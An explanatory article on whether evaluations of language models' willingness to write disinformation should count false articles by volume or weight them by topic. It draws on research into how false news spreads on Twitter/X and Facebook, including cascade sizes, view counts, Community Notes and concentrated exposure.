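# Should AI-generated disinformation be evaluated by topic or by volume? What the spread of false news shows

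## What it means to evaluate disinformation by volume or by topic

Disinformation is false or misleading content made or spread to deceive. Misinformation is the wider term for false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who posts it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write either kind quickly and cheaply, so the companies that build them and some outside researchers test how readily a model will write false stories on request. The simplest way to report the results is by volume, which means counting the false items the model produces, or agrees to produce, and giving each the same weight. The alternative is to score by topic, the subject area of the false claim (politics, health, finance, entertainment and so on), and give more weight to topics where a false story is likely to do more harm.

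Volume and topic scores can rank models differently. Say a tester sends the same 100 requests for false news articles to two models. Model A writes 90 of the articles and model B writes 80, so A looks worse by volume. But suppose B writes more articles about politics than A does. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) found that false political stories spread further on Twitter than false stories about finance. If that holds for these articles too, B's output may reach more people than A's.

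### What a misuse evaluation is

Bosselut, Grossman and Newman (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, define misuse as using a model for what it was built to do, such as generating language, but with the aim of harming people. A misuse evaluation tests how much a model will or could help someone who wants to do that. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, describe how evaluators usually pick a risk, turn it into something they can observe, measure it, and judge the result against a standard of what is safe enough. For disinformation, they usually observe the model's answer to a prompt. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), for instance, automates this prompting across several languages and places.

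Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort evaluations into three layers, using misinformation as their example. Capability tests show whether a system is likely to produce false output. Studies of human interaction show whether that output deceives anyone, which depends on who uses the system and how. The third layer, systemic impact, covers effects on society at large, which depend on things like the presence of fact-checkers and trusted institutions. A count of false articles belongs entirely to the capability layer. Weighting the count by topic adds information from the other two layers to a capability score, and this causes most of the difficulty.

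### Reposts, views and viewers

Reach is the number of people or accounts an item gets to. Researchers and platforms measure it in at least three ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable.

Much of the research on how false stories spread uses reposts, because outsiders could collect them. The unit is the cascade, which is one original post and the unbroken chain of reposts that follows from it. A cascade's size is the number of users who took part in it, so it leaves out people who read the post without reposting it. In the scheme that Vosoughi and colleagues use, a rumour that ten people post separately and nobody reposts has ten cascades of size one. A rumour that two people post, with 100 retweets for each post, has two cascades of size 100. Counting only original posts would make the first rumour look bigger, which illustrates the objection to measuring by volume.

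Views come closer to what matters, but they count events, not people. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* counts a view when a piece of content covers at least half the screen for at least a quarter of a second. Someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. X has similar rules. According to its *About view counts*, looking at a post on the web and then on a phone counts as two views, and authors' views of their own posts count too. J-Source, a Canadian journalism site, gives an example of how easily readers can confuse views with viewers. A set of Facebook sources of health misinformation received 3.8 billion views in a year. That is more than the number of Facebook users, but it doesn't show that everyone on the platform saw some of the misinformation, because a much smaller group of people seeing many such posts each could produce the same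 total.

Repost counts may be a poor substitute for view counts, because the two may not rise at a steady rate relative to each other. Sharing is more public than reading, and Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people choose what to share partly by how they expect others to react. Platforms also show people posts that nobody they know has shared. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, 39.0% of views in the US Facebook Feed in the first quarter of 2026 were of "unconnected posts", which come from outside a person's friends, groups and followed pages. Such a post can reach a large audience with hardly any reposts.

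### Harm as a product of three numbers

All of this fits into one formula. For each topic d, let n_d be the number of false items that people put into circulation, r_d the mean number of exposures per item, and h_d the mean harm per exposure. Then

expected harm = Σ_d (n_d × r_d × h_d)

where the sum runs over all topics. Harm per exposure is the average damage done each time one person sees an item, through changed belief, changed behaviour or some other loss. The idea of multiplying a likelihood by an impact is an old one in security work, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, already recommended it for thinking about misuse. Jennifer Allen, who with Duncan Watts and David Rand studied headlines about the COVID-19 vaccine, gives the version closest to r × h in MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm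 on Facebook* (2024): potential harm "results from the combination of persuasion and exposure."

The two models from earlier can illustrate the terms, with the 100 requests now split evenly between politics and finance. The figures below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False political articles written | 40 | 50 |
| False financial articles written | 50 | 30 |
| Volume | 90 | 80 |
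| Exposures, if a political article gets 1,000 and a financial one 200 | 50,000 | 56,000 |
| Harm, if one exposure does 1 unit of harm in politics and 3 in finance | 70,000 | 68,000 |

A is worse by volume, but B is worse by number of exposures. A is worse again if the measure includes harm per exposure, because in this example a reader who believes a false financial story loses more than one who believes a false political story.

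Ranking models by volume assumes that r × h is the same for every topic. This assumption is weaker than it may sound, since r and h can each vary as long as they offset one another, and moderate differences often leave the ranking unchanged. B wrote ten more political articles than A and twenty fewer financial ones, so B is worse only if a political article does more than twice as much harm as a financial one. Weighting by spread alone multiplies each topic's result by a spread weight, which reflects how far such content is expected to travel. That assumes h is equal across topics and r is known. In the example, r is five times as high for politics, so B ranks as worse unless harm per exposure is more than two and a half times as high for finance as for politics. Full weighting by topic needs both r and h, but ranking models requires only their ratios between topics, which are easier to estimate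 than absolute levels of harm.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an AI model that grades each response on a four-level scale combining how severe the harm could be with how likely it is. This differs from plain counting, but the model estimates the likelihood without outside data, such as records of what spread.

The units of r and h in the formula have to match. If r counts views, then h is harm per view, and a person's seventh view of a post counts as much as the first, which is probably wrong. If r counts distinct viewers, h has to be harm per person. The average in h should also be taken over exposures, not items. If the most believable stories on a topic also spread the most, an experiment that shows every headline to equal numbers of people will understate the harm. Finally, n and r are not independent. Because attention is limited, a thousand more false articles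 on one topic may mostly compete with each other, raising n but lowering r, so that total harm changes much less than n does.

### What would have happened anyway

Expected harm is still not quite what a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know. People wrote false articles before language models existed. Marginal harm is the harm that occurs with the model minus the harm that would have occurred without it:

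marginal harm = Σ_d (n_d × r_d × h_d) − Σ_d (n′_d × r′_d × h′_d)

with the primed terms standing for the world without the model. A model can raise marginal harm by adding items, by making each one spread further, or by making each one more convincing. If it merely writes what a paid writer would have written equally well, it adds nothing. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) makes the underlying point, that AI authorship does not in itself make a post less truthful or more destabilising than the same words from a person.

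The contents of the second sum depend on the baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the additional risk relative to older technology, closed models (those whose developers do not release the underlying files), or some other reference point, and they ask analysts to specify which. They also want the calculation to include existing defences. For disinformation, these would include a platform's removal of false posts, which lowers r whether a person or a machine wrote the post.

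Subtracting the same baseline from two models doesn't change which is worse, though it can change how much worse it is in relative terms. Suppose paid writers would have produced 40 of the political articles anyway, with the same spread and effect. That takes 40,000 units off both totals in the table, leaving 30,000 for A and 28,000 for B. A is still worse, but each model now looks less than half as harmful as before. If the operator could instead download a free model that writes all 100 articles just as well, the marginal harm of both A and B is close to zero and the ranking hardly matters. The baseline is therefore mostly useful for deciding whether to worry about either model, and r × h for deciding which one to worry about more.

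### The case for each

Counting outputs has several advantages. Anyone with the same prompts can repeat the test, so a model that writes 90 false articles can be compared with one that writes 80, even if different teams ran the tests a year apart. Nobody has to forecast what will happen to the articles afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues note that predictions of downstream impact rest on many ambiguous choices and give uncertain results, while evidence gathered after release comes too late to guide the release. A count also measures something the developer controls. The developer can change how a model answers a request for a false story about a bank, but not how a social media platform later ranks that story, and a score that depends on the platform could change even if the model stayed the same.

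However, most false content that people post barely spreads. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that misinformation has no effect until somebody sees it, that a great deal of it already sits online unnoticed, and that the main constraint is reaching people, not writing the content. If they are right, a test that treats every article alike mostly counts articles that would never matter, and a developer who works to lower the count may fix the wrong refusals. Weidinger and colleagues make a milder proposal, that fact-checkers and other experts draw up criteria for high-risk output, which could include whether it concerns law, medicine or news. They add that false content may do more harm before an election, but concede that ideas like newsworthiness are hard to turn into a metric because their meaning differs from place to place. The argument from unseen content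 supports weighting by reach, but it supports weighting by topic only if topic predicts reach well enough to be useful, which is an empirical question.

### Which evidence bears on which term

Evidence on r comes from exposure records and, less directly, from repost records. Platforms hold the best exposure data but publish little of it, so outsiders collect their own. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021), journalists took snapshots of users' news feeds and counted how often links to each website appeared. They counted a post several times if it stayed in someone's feed for several days. Repost records are more plentiful, but they are evidence about r only if the number of views per repost is roughly the same across topics. Repost totals also need careful reading because X excludes quote posts, in which a user reposts with a comment, from its repost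 count.

Estimates of h come mainly from experiments. Allen, Watts and Rand showed survey participants headlines drawn at random from 130 vaccine stories and measured the change in their intention to get vaccinated. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, then combined those predictions with Facebook's data on how many users had viewed each link, as MIT Sloan describes. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring r and h together, but it covers only one topic. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* (2024) combines surveys with Twitter data to estimate how many users both saw a story and were likely to believe it, because people who see the same story are not equally likely to accept it. Where no measurements exist, researchers can use structured judgement. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) applies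 a model for assessing what consequences a false claim might have, whom they would affect (from one individual to a whole society), and in some cases how severe and lasting they would be.

Persuasion may be too narrow a measure of h. Influence operations are organised and usually covert efforts to sway public opinion or debate. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe and aim instead to change what they talk about. An experiment that measures only belief would put h near zero for a story that achieved this aim without changing beliefs.

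Model tests give only partial evidence about n. They show what a model will write when a tester asks, while n is what people actually publish, which depends on who is asking and for what purpose. Reports on real operations fill some of that gap. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign, including planted articles and mass commenting, and discusses each campaign's impact separately from its output. Such reports leave out whatever the company failed to catch, but separating impact from output is still useful because n can rise a lot with little change in r or h. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as unresolved.

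## How far false stories spread on Twitter and X, by topic

Much of what researchers know about topic and reach comes from one dataset. For their 2018 paper, Vosoughi and colleagues collected about 126,000 cascades from Twitter, now called X, covering 2006 to 2017. The cascades included more than 4.5 million posts and reposts by about 3 million people. Twitter funded the work and gave the researchers access to its full archive.

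The researchers searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites: Snopes, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, TruthOrFiction, Hoax-Slayer and the Urban Legends pages of About.com. They counted the post being replied to as an instance of the story, then looked for other English-language posts with the same link, image or text. When two sites had checked the same story, their verdicts matched 95 to 98% of the time, and no story was rated true by one site and false by another. The final set had 2,448 stories, of which 1,699 were false, 490 true and the rest mixed.

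The researchers took four measurements of each cascade. Size is the number of users who took part, not the number who saw the post. Depth is the longest chain of reposts from the original post, and maximum breadth is the largest number of users at any one depth. Structural virality is the average number of steps between two users in the cascade. If 100 people repost a celebrity directly, the cascade has a depth of 1, a breadth of 100 and a structural virality of just under 2. If 100 people instead pass a post along in a chain, each reposting from the person before, the size is the same, but the depth is 100, the breadth is 1 and the structural virality is 34.

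False stories scored higher than true ones on all four measures. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The researchers had removed accounts that looked automated, but the gap remained when they put them back. People who spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so popular accounts don't explain the gap. In a statistical model that controlled for followers, account age and activity, the odds of a repost were about 70% higher for a false story. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as one reason. False stories differed more from what users had seen over the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

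Most cascades, true or false, were never reposted. The counts in the paper's supplement imply that 39% of false cascades and 25% of true ones got at least one repost.

In the same counts, people independently posted the average false story about as often as the average true one, starting about 49 separate cascades for the false story and about 50 for the true one. A larger share of true stories than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate cascades. But a false cascade had 43 users on average, compared with 8 for a true one.

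### Politics against the other topics

Vosoughi and colleagues sorted the stories into seven topics, mostly using the fact-checkers' own tags, and three students labelled the unclear cases. Health was not one of the topics. Any health stories were presumably classed under science or urban legends, so the dataset can't be used to compare how far false health stories and false political stories spread.

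False political stories travelled deeper and more broadly than other false stories, and involved more people. They reached 20,000 people nearly three times faster than other false stories reached 10,000. The table below gives more detail by topic. Its second and third columns of figures are calculations from the supplement.

| Topic | False cascades | Share with at least one repost | Typical size (users) | Largest size (users) |
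| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 27,600 | 63% | 3.5 | 46,895 |
| Terrorism and war | 8,054 | 53% | 2.4 | 13,727 |
| Entertainment | 6,046 | 29% | 1.7 | 13,574 |
| Business | 11,086 | 26% | 1.4 | 23,719 |
| Urban legends | 16,458 | 20% | 1.5 | 34,919 |
| Natural disasters | 1,318 | 19% | 1.4 | 1,631 |
| Science and technology | 12,043 | 17% | 1.4 | 31,342 |

"Typical size" is the geometric mean, an average taken on a logarithmic scale so that a few huge cascades don't dominate it. Converting the published logarithms to sizes assumes they are base 10, which fits the other figures. The share for terrorism and war is the non-political total minus the other non-political topics, because the supplement appears to have a copying error there.

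False political stories spread further than false stories on other topics in large part because they are more likely to be reposted at all. Politics leads business by more than nine standard errors but leads terrorism and war by only about two, so the order of the top two topics is uncertain.

The ranking of the other topics depends on the statistic used. Terrorism and war comes second by typical size, but its largest cascade is less than half the size of the largest for urban legends or science. The main paper lists politics, urban legends and science as the topics that spread to the most people, while the supplement lists entertainment instead of science.

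Expected harm depends on the ordinary average, which includes the huge cascades at full value, but the supplement reports averages by topic only on the logarithmic scale. The two kinds of average can differ greatly. For all false stories together, the geometric mean is about 2 users and the ordinary average is 43. Spread weights therefore can't be taken directly from the table. Its figures for false political and false business stories give a ratio of 2.5 (3.5 divided by 1.4), but the true ratio could be well above or below that.

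### Who chose the stories

This dataset includes only stories that fact-checkers investigated, and fact-checkers may prefer stories that are already popular. Vosoughi and colleagues tested for this with a second sample. They used software to detect spreading stories in about 3 million English-language posts from 2016, and three students separately judged whether the stories were true. Removing false alarms and anything the six sites had covered left 169 stories and 13,240 cascades. The students agreed on 90% of the cascades.

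In the second sample, false stories again spread further than true ones, but the gap was narrower. The typical false cascade had about 1.5 users and the typical true one 1.2, compared with 2.1 and 1.5 in the main data. The software could find only stories that were already spreading, and the researchers concede that the sample may underrepresent those that never spread widely.

More importantly for spread weights, this check compares true stories with false ones but doesn't repeat the comparison between topics. Fact-checkers might take up a political claim once it is already popular, but a business claim because a reader asked about it. Political stories in the main data would then seem to spread more widely than business stories, even if the average false post on each topic spread equally well.

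The choice of fact-checker can reverse even the main result. In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022) studied 15,256 posts that ordinary users chose to check in Birdwatch. This was the pilot for Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate corrections, which appear on a post once raters with differing views agree. Misleading posts got about 37% fewer reposts than posts that users had judged not misleading, after allowing for followers and other features of the account. Few people outside the pilot could see the notes at the time, so the notes probably didn't cause the difference. Drolsbach and Pröllochs think part of the explanation is that users tend to check posts by accounts with large followings, while professionals tend to check stories from smaller ones. Only 6% of the posts were in the "not misleading" group, and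 users who write a note defending a post probably choose one that already has a lot of attention.

A later Birdwatch study, *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023), compared misleading posts with each other. Posts that users found easy to believe spread further, but posts they considered harmful spread less than those they considered harmless. If this pattern is general, reach and harm per exposure partly offset each other, and a score weighted by reach alone would give the most weight to content that does relatively little damage. However, users judged harmfulness themselves, and the sample has the same selection problem as the earlier one.

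### What remains after matching on size

Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader because of their size. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) tested how much of the 2018 result this could explain. They drew subsamples of true and false cascades with the same distribution of sizes, and the differences in structure almost entirely disappeared. False stories do produce larger cascades, but those cascades are shaped much like true ones of the same size.

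The method can detect differences in shape. When Juul and Ugander applied it to an older Twitter dataset of videos, pictures, news and petitions, the differences persisted after matching.

In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul explains the intuition with a simple model from epidemiology. At each step, a person who has shared a story either gets someone else to share it or loses interest, and the odds are the same for everyone. A cascade of four people always takes three successful shares and four losses of interest, whether the people form a chain or the other three all copy the first. Making the story more infectious therefore makes large cascades more common but doesn't change the mix of shapes among cascades of exactly four. So if true and false stories have the same mix of shapes at every cascade size, the simplest explanation is that they spread in the same way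 and differ mainly in infectiousness (R), the average number of further reposts each repost causes.

In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that demoting accounts with huge followings, or warning users about posts that have come through long chains of shares, would slow true stories as much as false ones. He prefers measures that make people less likely to pass on false stories in particular, such as prompting them to think about accuracy before they share.

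If the same held for topics, a spread weight would need only one number per topic, without depth or breadth. But Juul and Ugander compared true stories with false ones, not politics with finance. Their result for petitions and videos is a reason not to assume that topics differ only in R.

Depth and breadth are also hard to trust because Twitter's data credits every repost to the original poster, even if the user found the post through a friend's repost. Vosoughi and colleagues therefore had to infer the chains of reposts. If a user followed an earlier reposter but not the original author, they assumed the user had copied the reposter. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt about 40,000 of these cascades under nine other sets of assumptions, which varied how much credit went to users with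 many followers and to users who had reposted recently. For cascades of 100 or more users, any two reconstructions typically shared less than a fifth of their links. The distributions of depth, breadth and structural virality differed significantly in 122 of 135 comparisons.

Nobody knows which version is right, because no outside researcher has the true chains, and DeVerna and colleagues don't claim that theirs are more accurate. But size doesn't depend on who copied whom. It is the only measurement that is unaffected by both criticisms, and it is also the closest to reach.

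### From infectiousness to reach

The link between infectiousness and reach is easy to derive. Suppose s people share a story at the start, and each share causes R further reposts on average, with R below 1. The first round of reposts has sR people, the next has sR², and so on. Adding them all up gives

expected size = s + sR + sR² + … = s / (1 − R)

With 100 initial sharers, the expected size is 200 if R is 0.5, 500 if R is 0.8, and 1,000 if R is 0.9. Raising R by only 0.1, from 0.8 to 0.9, doubles the expected size because it halves the denominator, 1 − R. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the cascade stops only when it runs out of new people.

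To estimate R on Twitter, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, counted how many reposts each post or repost in the 2018 data directly produced. The average was 0.977 for false stories and 0.879 for true ones. With one initial sharer, the formula gives average cascade sizes of about 43 and 8 users, the same as before. This agreement isn't evidence for the model, because every user in a cascade except the first is there through a repost, so the figures have to match. But an 11% difference in R corresponds to a fivefold difference in average cascade size.

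That sensitivity makes it risky to set spread weights by estimating R. If R for false stories were 0.970, the average cascade would have 33 users, and if it were 0.985, it would have 67, so an error in the second decimal place could double a topic's weight. Measuring average cascade size directly is safer, although a few enormous cascades can still change that average a lot.

The averages are also a poor guide to any single post. The median number of reposts per share was zero for both true and false stories, and the standard deviation for false ones was 56. Even a correct spread weight would describe thousands of posts taken together and be nearly useless for predicting how far one article will spread.

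The number of initial sharers, s, matters just as much as R. A finance story with an R of 0.8 and 200 initial sharers reaches 1,000 people, the same as a political story with an R of 0.9 and 100 initial sharers. An operator can cancel out that difference between topics by using twice as many accounts, or a few accounts with large followings. In Pröllochs and Feuerriegel's regression, follower count had the largest coefficient. An increase of one standard deviation in followers, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with about 70% more reposts, while falsehood was associated with about 22% more. Someone testing a model can see an article's topic but doesn't know who will post it, so a weight based on topic leaves out what may be the larger influence on reach.

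Two cautions apply to this regression. It relies on the inferred chains, which determine how many reposts each user gets credit for, so a different reconstruction could change the coefficients. It also suggests that R isn't constant. Reposting declined as stories aged, more sharply for false stories. It also declined with distance from the original post, but less sharply for false stories. The second pattern is hard to reconcile with Juul and Ugander's finding, since a smaller decline with distance should give false stories deeper cascades at a given size. One possible reason is that the regression gives most of its weight to the largest cascades, because they contain most of the shares.

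### COVID-19 rumours and other platforms

Solovev and Pröllochs (2022), in *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 10,610 cascades about COVID-19 from January 2020 to spring 2021, using three fact-checking sites. False stories were again more viral than true ones on average, with the advantage appearing when the original post contained many words expressing anger, disgust or contempt. Words associated with shame, pride or guilt went with less spread. The pattern held for both health and political stories, so two false posts on the same topic can spread very differently depending on their wording.

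The summary figures in the paper also allow a rough comparison of topics, with true, false and mixed stories taken together:

| | Politics | Health | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascades | 8,157 | 4,116 | 1,297 |
| Average reposts per cascade | 2,498 | 2,486 | 1,092 |
| Average followers of the original poster | 2.55 million | 2.53 million | 0.82 million |

Political and health posts spread equally far here. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the categories overlap. If "other" means neither political nor health, then about 2,960 of the 4,116 health cascades, or nearly three quarters, were also political. During the pandemic, a claim about masks or vaccines was often also a claim about a government. A scoring system that gives each article exactly one topic would have to choose arbitrarily for such claims.

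Posts in the "other" column got fewer than half as many reposts as posts about politics and health, but their authors had only about a third as many followers. Per thousand followers, they got more reposts, about 1.3 against 1.0. Dividing one average by another is crude, especially when a few authors have tens of millions of followers. Still, the apparent difference between topics could easily be a difference between the people who post about them.

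The cascades in this dataset are also more than 70 times larger on average than those in the 2018 data. The pandemic may explain some of the difference, but the collection method probably explains more. Solovev and Pröllochs kept posts that had drawn a reply with a link to a fact-check, and over half of the people who posted them had verified accounts. The 2018 team also searched for every other post of the same story, which added tens of thousands that nobody had reposted. Ratios between topics within one dataset may still be informative, but absolute figures from different datasets are not comparable.

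Not all research on the pandemic found that false news spread more than true news. Solovev and Pröllochs describe a 2020 paper by Cinelli and colleagues, who sorted news sources into reliable and unreliable ones and found no significant difference in how their COVID-19 content spread. This differs from comparing true and false stories, because reliable outlets sometimes publish false stories and unreliable ones publish many true ones. Labels on individual stories are more relevant for judging a language model, which writes individual articles and has no reputation as an outlet.

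Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found higher structural virality for false news than for true news on the Chinese platform Weibo, as on Twitter, though Juul and Ugander's result leaves open how much of that difference comes from cascade size. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) built cascades from Twitter replies about the Chilean protests and the pandemic, and found that false content took 2 hours to reach a size that true content took 6 hours to reach. On Facebook, however, Vosoughi and colleagues note that a 2014 analysis of about 4,000 rumours found more shares per rumour for true stories than for false ones. They attribute this partly to a smaller sample that ended before false news took off. None of these results gives a ratio between topics that an evaluator could use.

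### What Community Notes changed

Twitter began showing user-written corrections to more users in October 2022 and renamed the system Community Notes. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, measured what happens to a post after a note appears on it. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. On 6,757 of them, the note gained enough support to appear. They compared each of these posts with a weighted combination of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights to match the noted post's history of views, reposts, likes and replies before its note appeared.

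| | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Community Notes reduce total reposts only slightly because they arrive late. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of a post cut its total reposts by about 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours cut them by 0.1%. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, also identifies delay as the main limit on the notes' overall effect.

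The gap between reposts and views is a problem for all research that measures spread by reposts. After a note appeared, a post gained 46% fewer reposts than it otherwise would have, but only 13.5% fewer views, or about 60% more views per repost. If notes are more common on some topics than others, repost records from X will understate how many views the topics with more notes get. This is most likely for politics, since *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports earlier findings that political posts account for a large share of the notes on display. Its own main result is that users who received a note didn't post significantly less misleading content afterwards, so notes seem to reduce the spread of individual posts but not the number of misleading posts.

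Community Notes probably don't change the ranking of topics. If every false political post got a note and no other post did, an average effect of 11.6% would reduce the political advantage in reposts by about an eighth, which is small compared with the differences between topics in the 2018 data.

Community Notes change the way posts spread. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts with and without notes whose cascades had grown by the same amount, much like Juul and Ugander's matching. The posts with notes had gained less depth and less structural virality. Notes seem to discourage reposting more among people who see a post through a chain of reposts than among those who get it directly from the author. A single value of R can't describe this effect, because a note lowers infectiousness more in some parts of the cascade than in others.

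An early test by X found that notes made individual users 25 to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. If a note cuts R, the average number of further reposts each repost leads to, by 30%, the formula for cascade size implies that later reposts should fall by 81% if R was 0.9 before the note, and by 46% if it was 0.5. The observed fall was 46%. Most posts may therefore no longer be spreading quickly from user to user when a note arrives, or they may be spreading largely through the author's own followers and X's recommendations.

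### A different platform with less open data

The other large change since the 2018 data is the growth of algorithmic recommendations. Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default for all users only in 2016, near the end of the period that the data cover. DeVerna and colleagues later cited an estimate that half of the posts in X's "For you" feed came from accounts the user didn't follow. R therefore depends partly on what the ranking system promotes, and the company can change that for one topic without changing it for others. DeVerna and colleagues raise the possibility that X actively promotes certain political figures. They contrast this with Meta's rival service, Threads, which has said that it won't push unwanted political posts into people's feeds. R for the same false political story could therefore differ widely between the two services.

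Research since 2018 has not fully kept up with these changes. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel, Juul and Ugander, and DeVerna and colleagues all reanalysed the cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues collected, so their points of agreement are not independent confirmations. Those cascades also predate today's language models. The 2018 method needs follower networks, which DeVerna and colleagues say are now usually infeasible to collect for large datasets. Facebook and Instagram provide only total counts for each cascade.

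Researchers outside X could still track how some posts spread in 2023. Slaughter and colleagues used the Community Notes data and code that X publishes, and queried the platform every five minutes for three weeks after each note was proposed. They recovered full public repost histories for 91% of the posts. But they could study only posts with at least one proposed note, and could not estimate how many misleading posts on X never get one.

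## How many people see false political and health content

Outside researchers rarely see a platform's own view counts. Meta made a partial exception for the 2020 US presidential election by working with academics on Facebook's logs. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) examined about 1 billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021.

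### Facebook during the 2020 election

To protect privacy, Meta gave the researchers data on individual cascades only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. Those posts drew 54.5% of the views. The researchers counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated it, or a matching post, false. About 114,000 posts qualified. They averaged 682 reshares each, compared with 697 for political posts and 919 for all posts.

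The gap in views was wider. The table covers only posts with at least 100 reshares. It separates posts by ordinary users from posts by Pages, the public profiles that celebrities, politicians and news outlets use.

| | Reached 100,000 views | Reached 1 million views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All posts by Pages | 24.4% | 1.8% |
| Misinformation posted by Pages | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| All posts by users | 8.2% | 1.9% |
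| Misinformation posted by users | 2.7% | 0.4% |

Misinformation got about a quarter fewer reshares than the average post, but misinformation from users reached 100,000 views only a third as often as users' posts in general. Judging by reshares would therefore have overestimated its audience. This is probably because users started 89% of the misinformation cascades, while Pages started more than half of all the large cascades. The median US user had 273 friends and the average Page had about 18,000 followers, so a user's post has to pass through many small groups of friends to reach as large an audience as a Page can reach without any reshares.

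When the researchers also compared posts from similar sources, controlling for subject and the kind of people who shared them, misinformation had larger cascades than other posts. So false posts did well compared with other posts by ordinary users, but ordinary users have small audiences.

Misinformation on Facebook spread more slowly than other content, unlike on Twitter. Its cascades were also deeper, even when the researchers compared cascades of the same size, whereas matching on size had removed nearly all such differences on Twitter. González-Bailón and colleagues suggest that Facebook's rules explain the deeper cascades. Pages that received two false ratings within 90 days lost visibility, and groups faced a similar penalty, but users didn't, so misinformation could still spread from friend to friend. Facebook extended the policy to users in 2021, and data from after that change could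 test this explanation.

The study's one result on topic is that misinformation posts about political news tended to have larger cascades. This was one of the strongest predictors of cascade size, after whether a Page had posted the item. The comparison is incomplete because Facebook didn't let fact-checkers rate politicians' own claims on their Pages, so some of the most widely seen political falsehoods may be missing.

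Daily views of large misinformation posts fell from about 50 million in early July to almost none just before the election, then jumped the day after it. The researchers think the simplest explanation is moderation, including emergency measures that Facebook introduced from October, and interest in politics presumably didn't collapse that autumn. But the decline began before October, and Meta didn't give the researchers the details they asked for. Average cascade size fell only from 770 reshares to 495, so most of the drop in views came from a fall in the number of large posts. Even so, a spread weight that an evaluator estimated in August would have been too high by November.

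### A small share of users sees most of it

About 1% of Facebook users accounted for most reshares of misinformation in the 2020 data, and they tended to be older and more conservative. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern for exposure in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*. They matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records and sampled posts from the accounts those users followed. They counted links to political stories from "fake news sources", meaning outlets that look like news organisations but lack their editorial standards.

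Those sources supplied 5.0% of the political links in people's feeds, but 1% of the voters accounted for 80% of the exposures. The average person in that 1% therefore had about 400 times as many exposures as the average person outside it. Excluding the heaviest users, fake news sources made up 1.18% of the political links in the average person's feed.

These are potential exposures, because Twitter didn't tell the researchers which posts people saw. The average voter outside the top group had 204 in the last month of the campaign. If people saw 5% of the posts in their feeds, as the researchers assume, that voter saw about 10. Grinberg and colleagues suspect that many of the heaviest users were partly automated accounts, in which case some of the 80% reached no one.

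Research on health has found small audiences too. In *The sources and correlates of exposure to vaccine-related (mis)information online*, Guess, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the web browsing of 7,320 Americans at various times between 2016 and 2019. Pages sceptical of vaccines made up 7.5% of the vaccine pages viewed. Over an average of 27 days, only 1.48% of respondents visited a sceptical page. The researchers convert this to 18.5% a year by assuming that everyone is equally likely to come across such a page at any time. The true figure is probably lower, because a few people made many of the visits. One respondent viewed 72 sceptical pages, while 99% viewed one or none.

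The same study gives a reason to distrust the lists of unreliable websites that most browsing research uses to identify misinformation. Only 21.5% of the views of vaccine-sceptical pages were on sites that Grinberg and colleagues had listed as untrustworthy, so a researcher who relied on that list would have missed most of these views.

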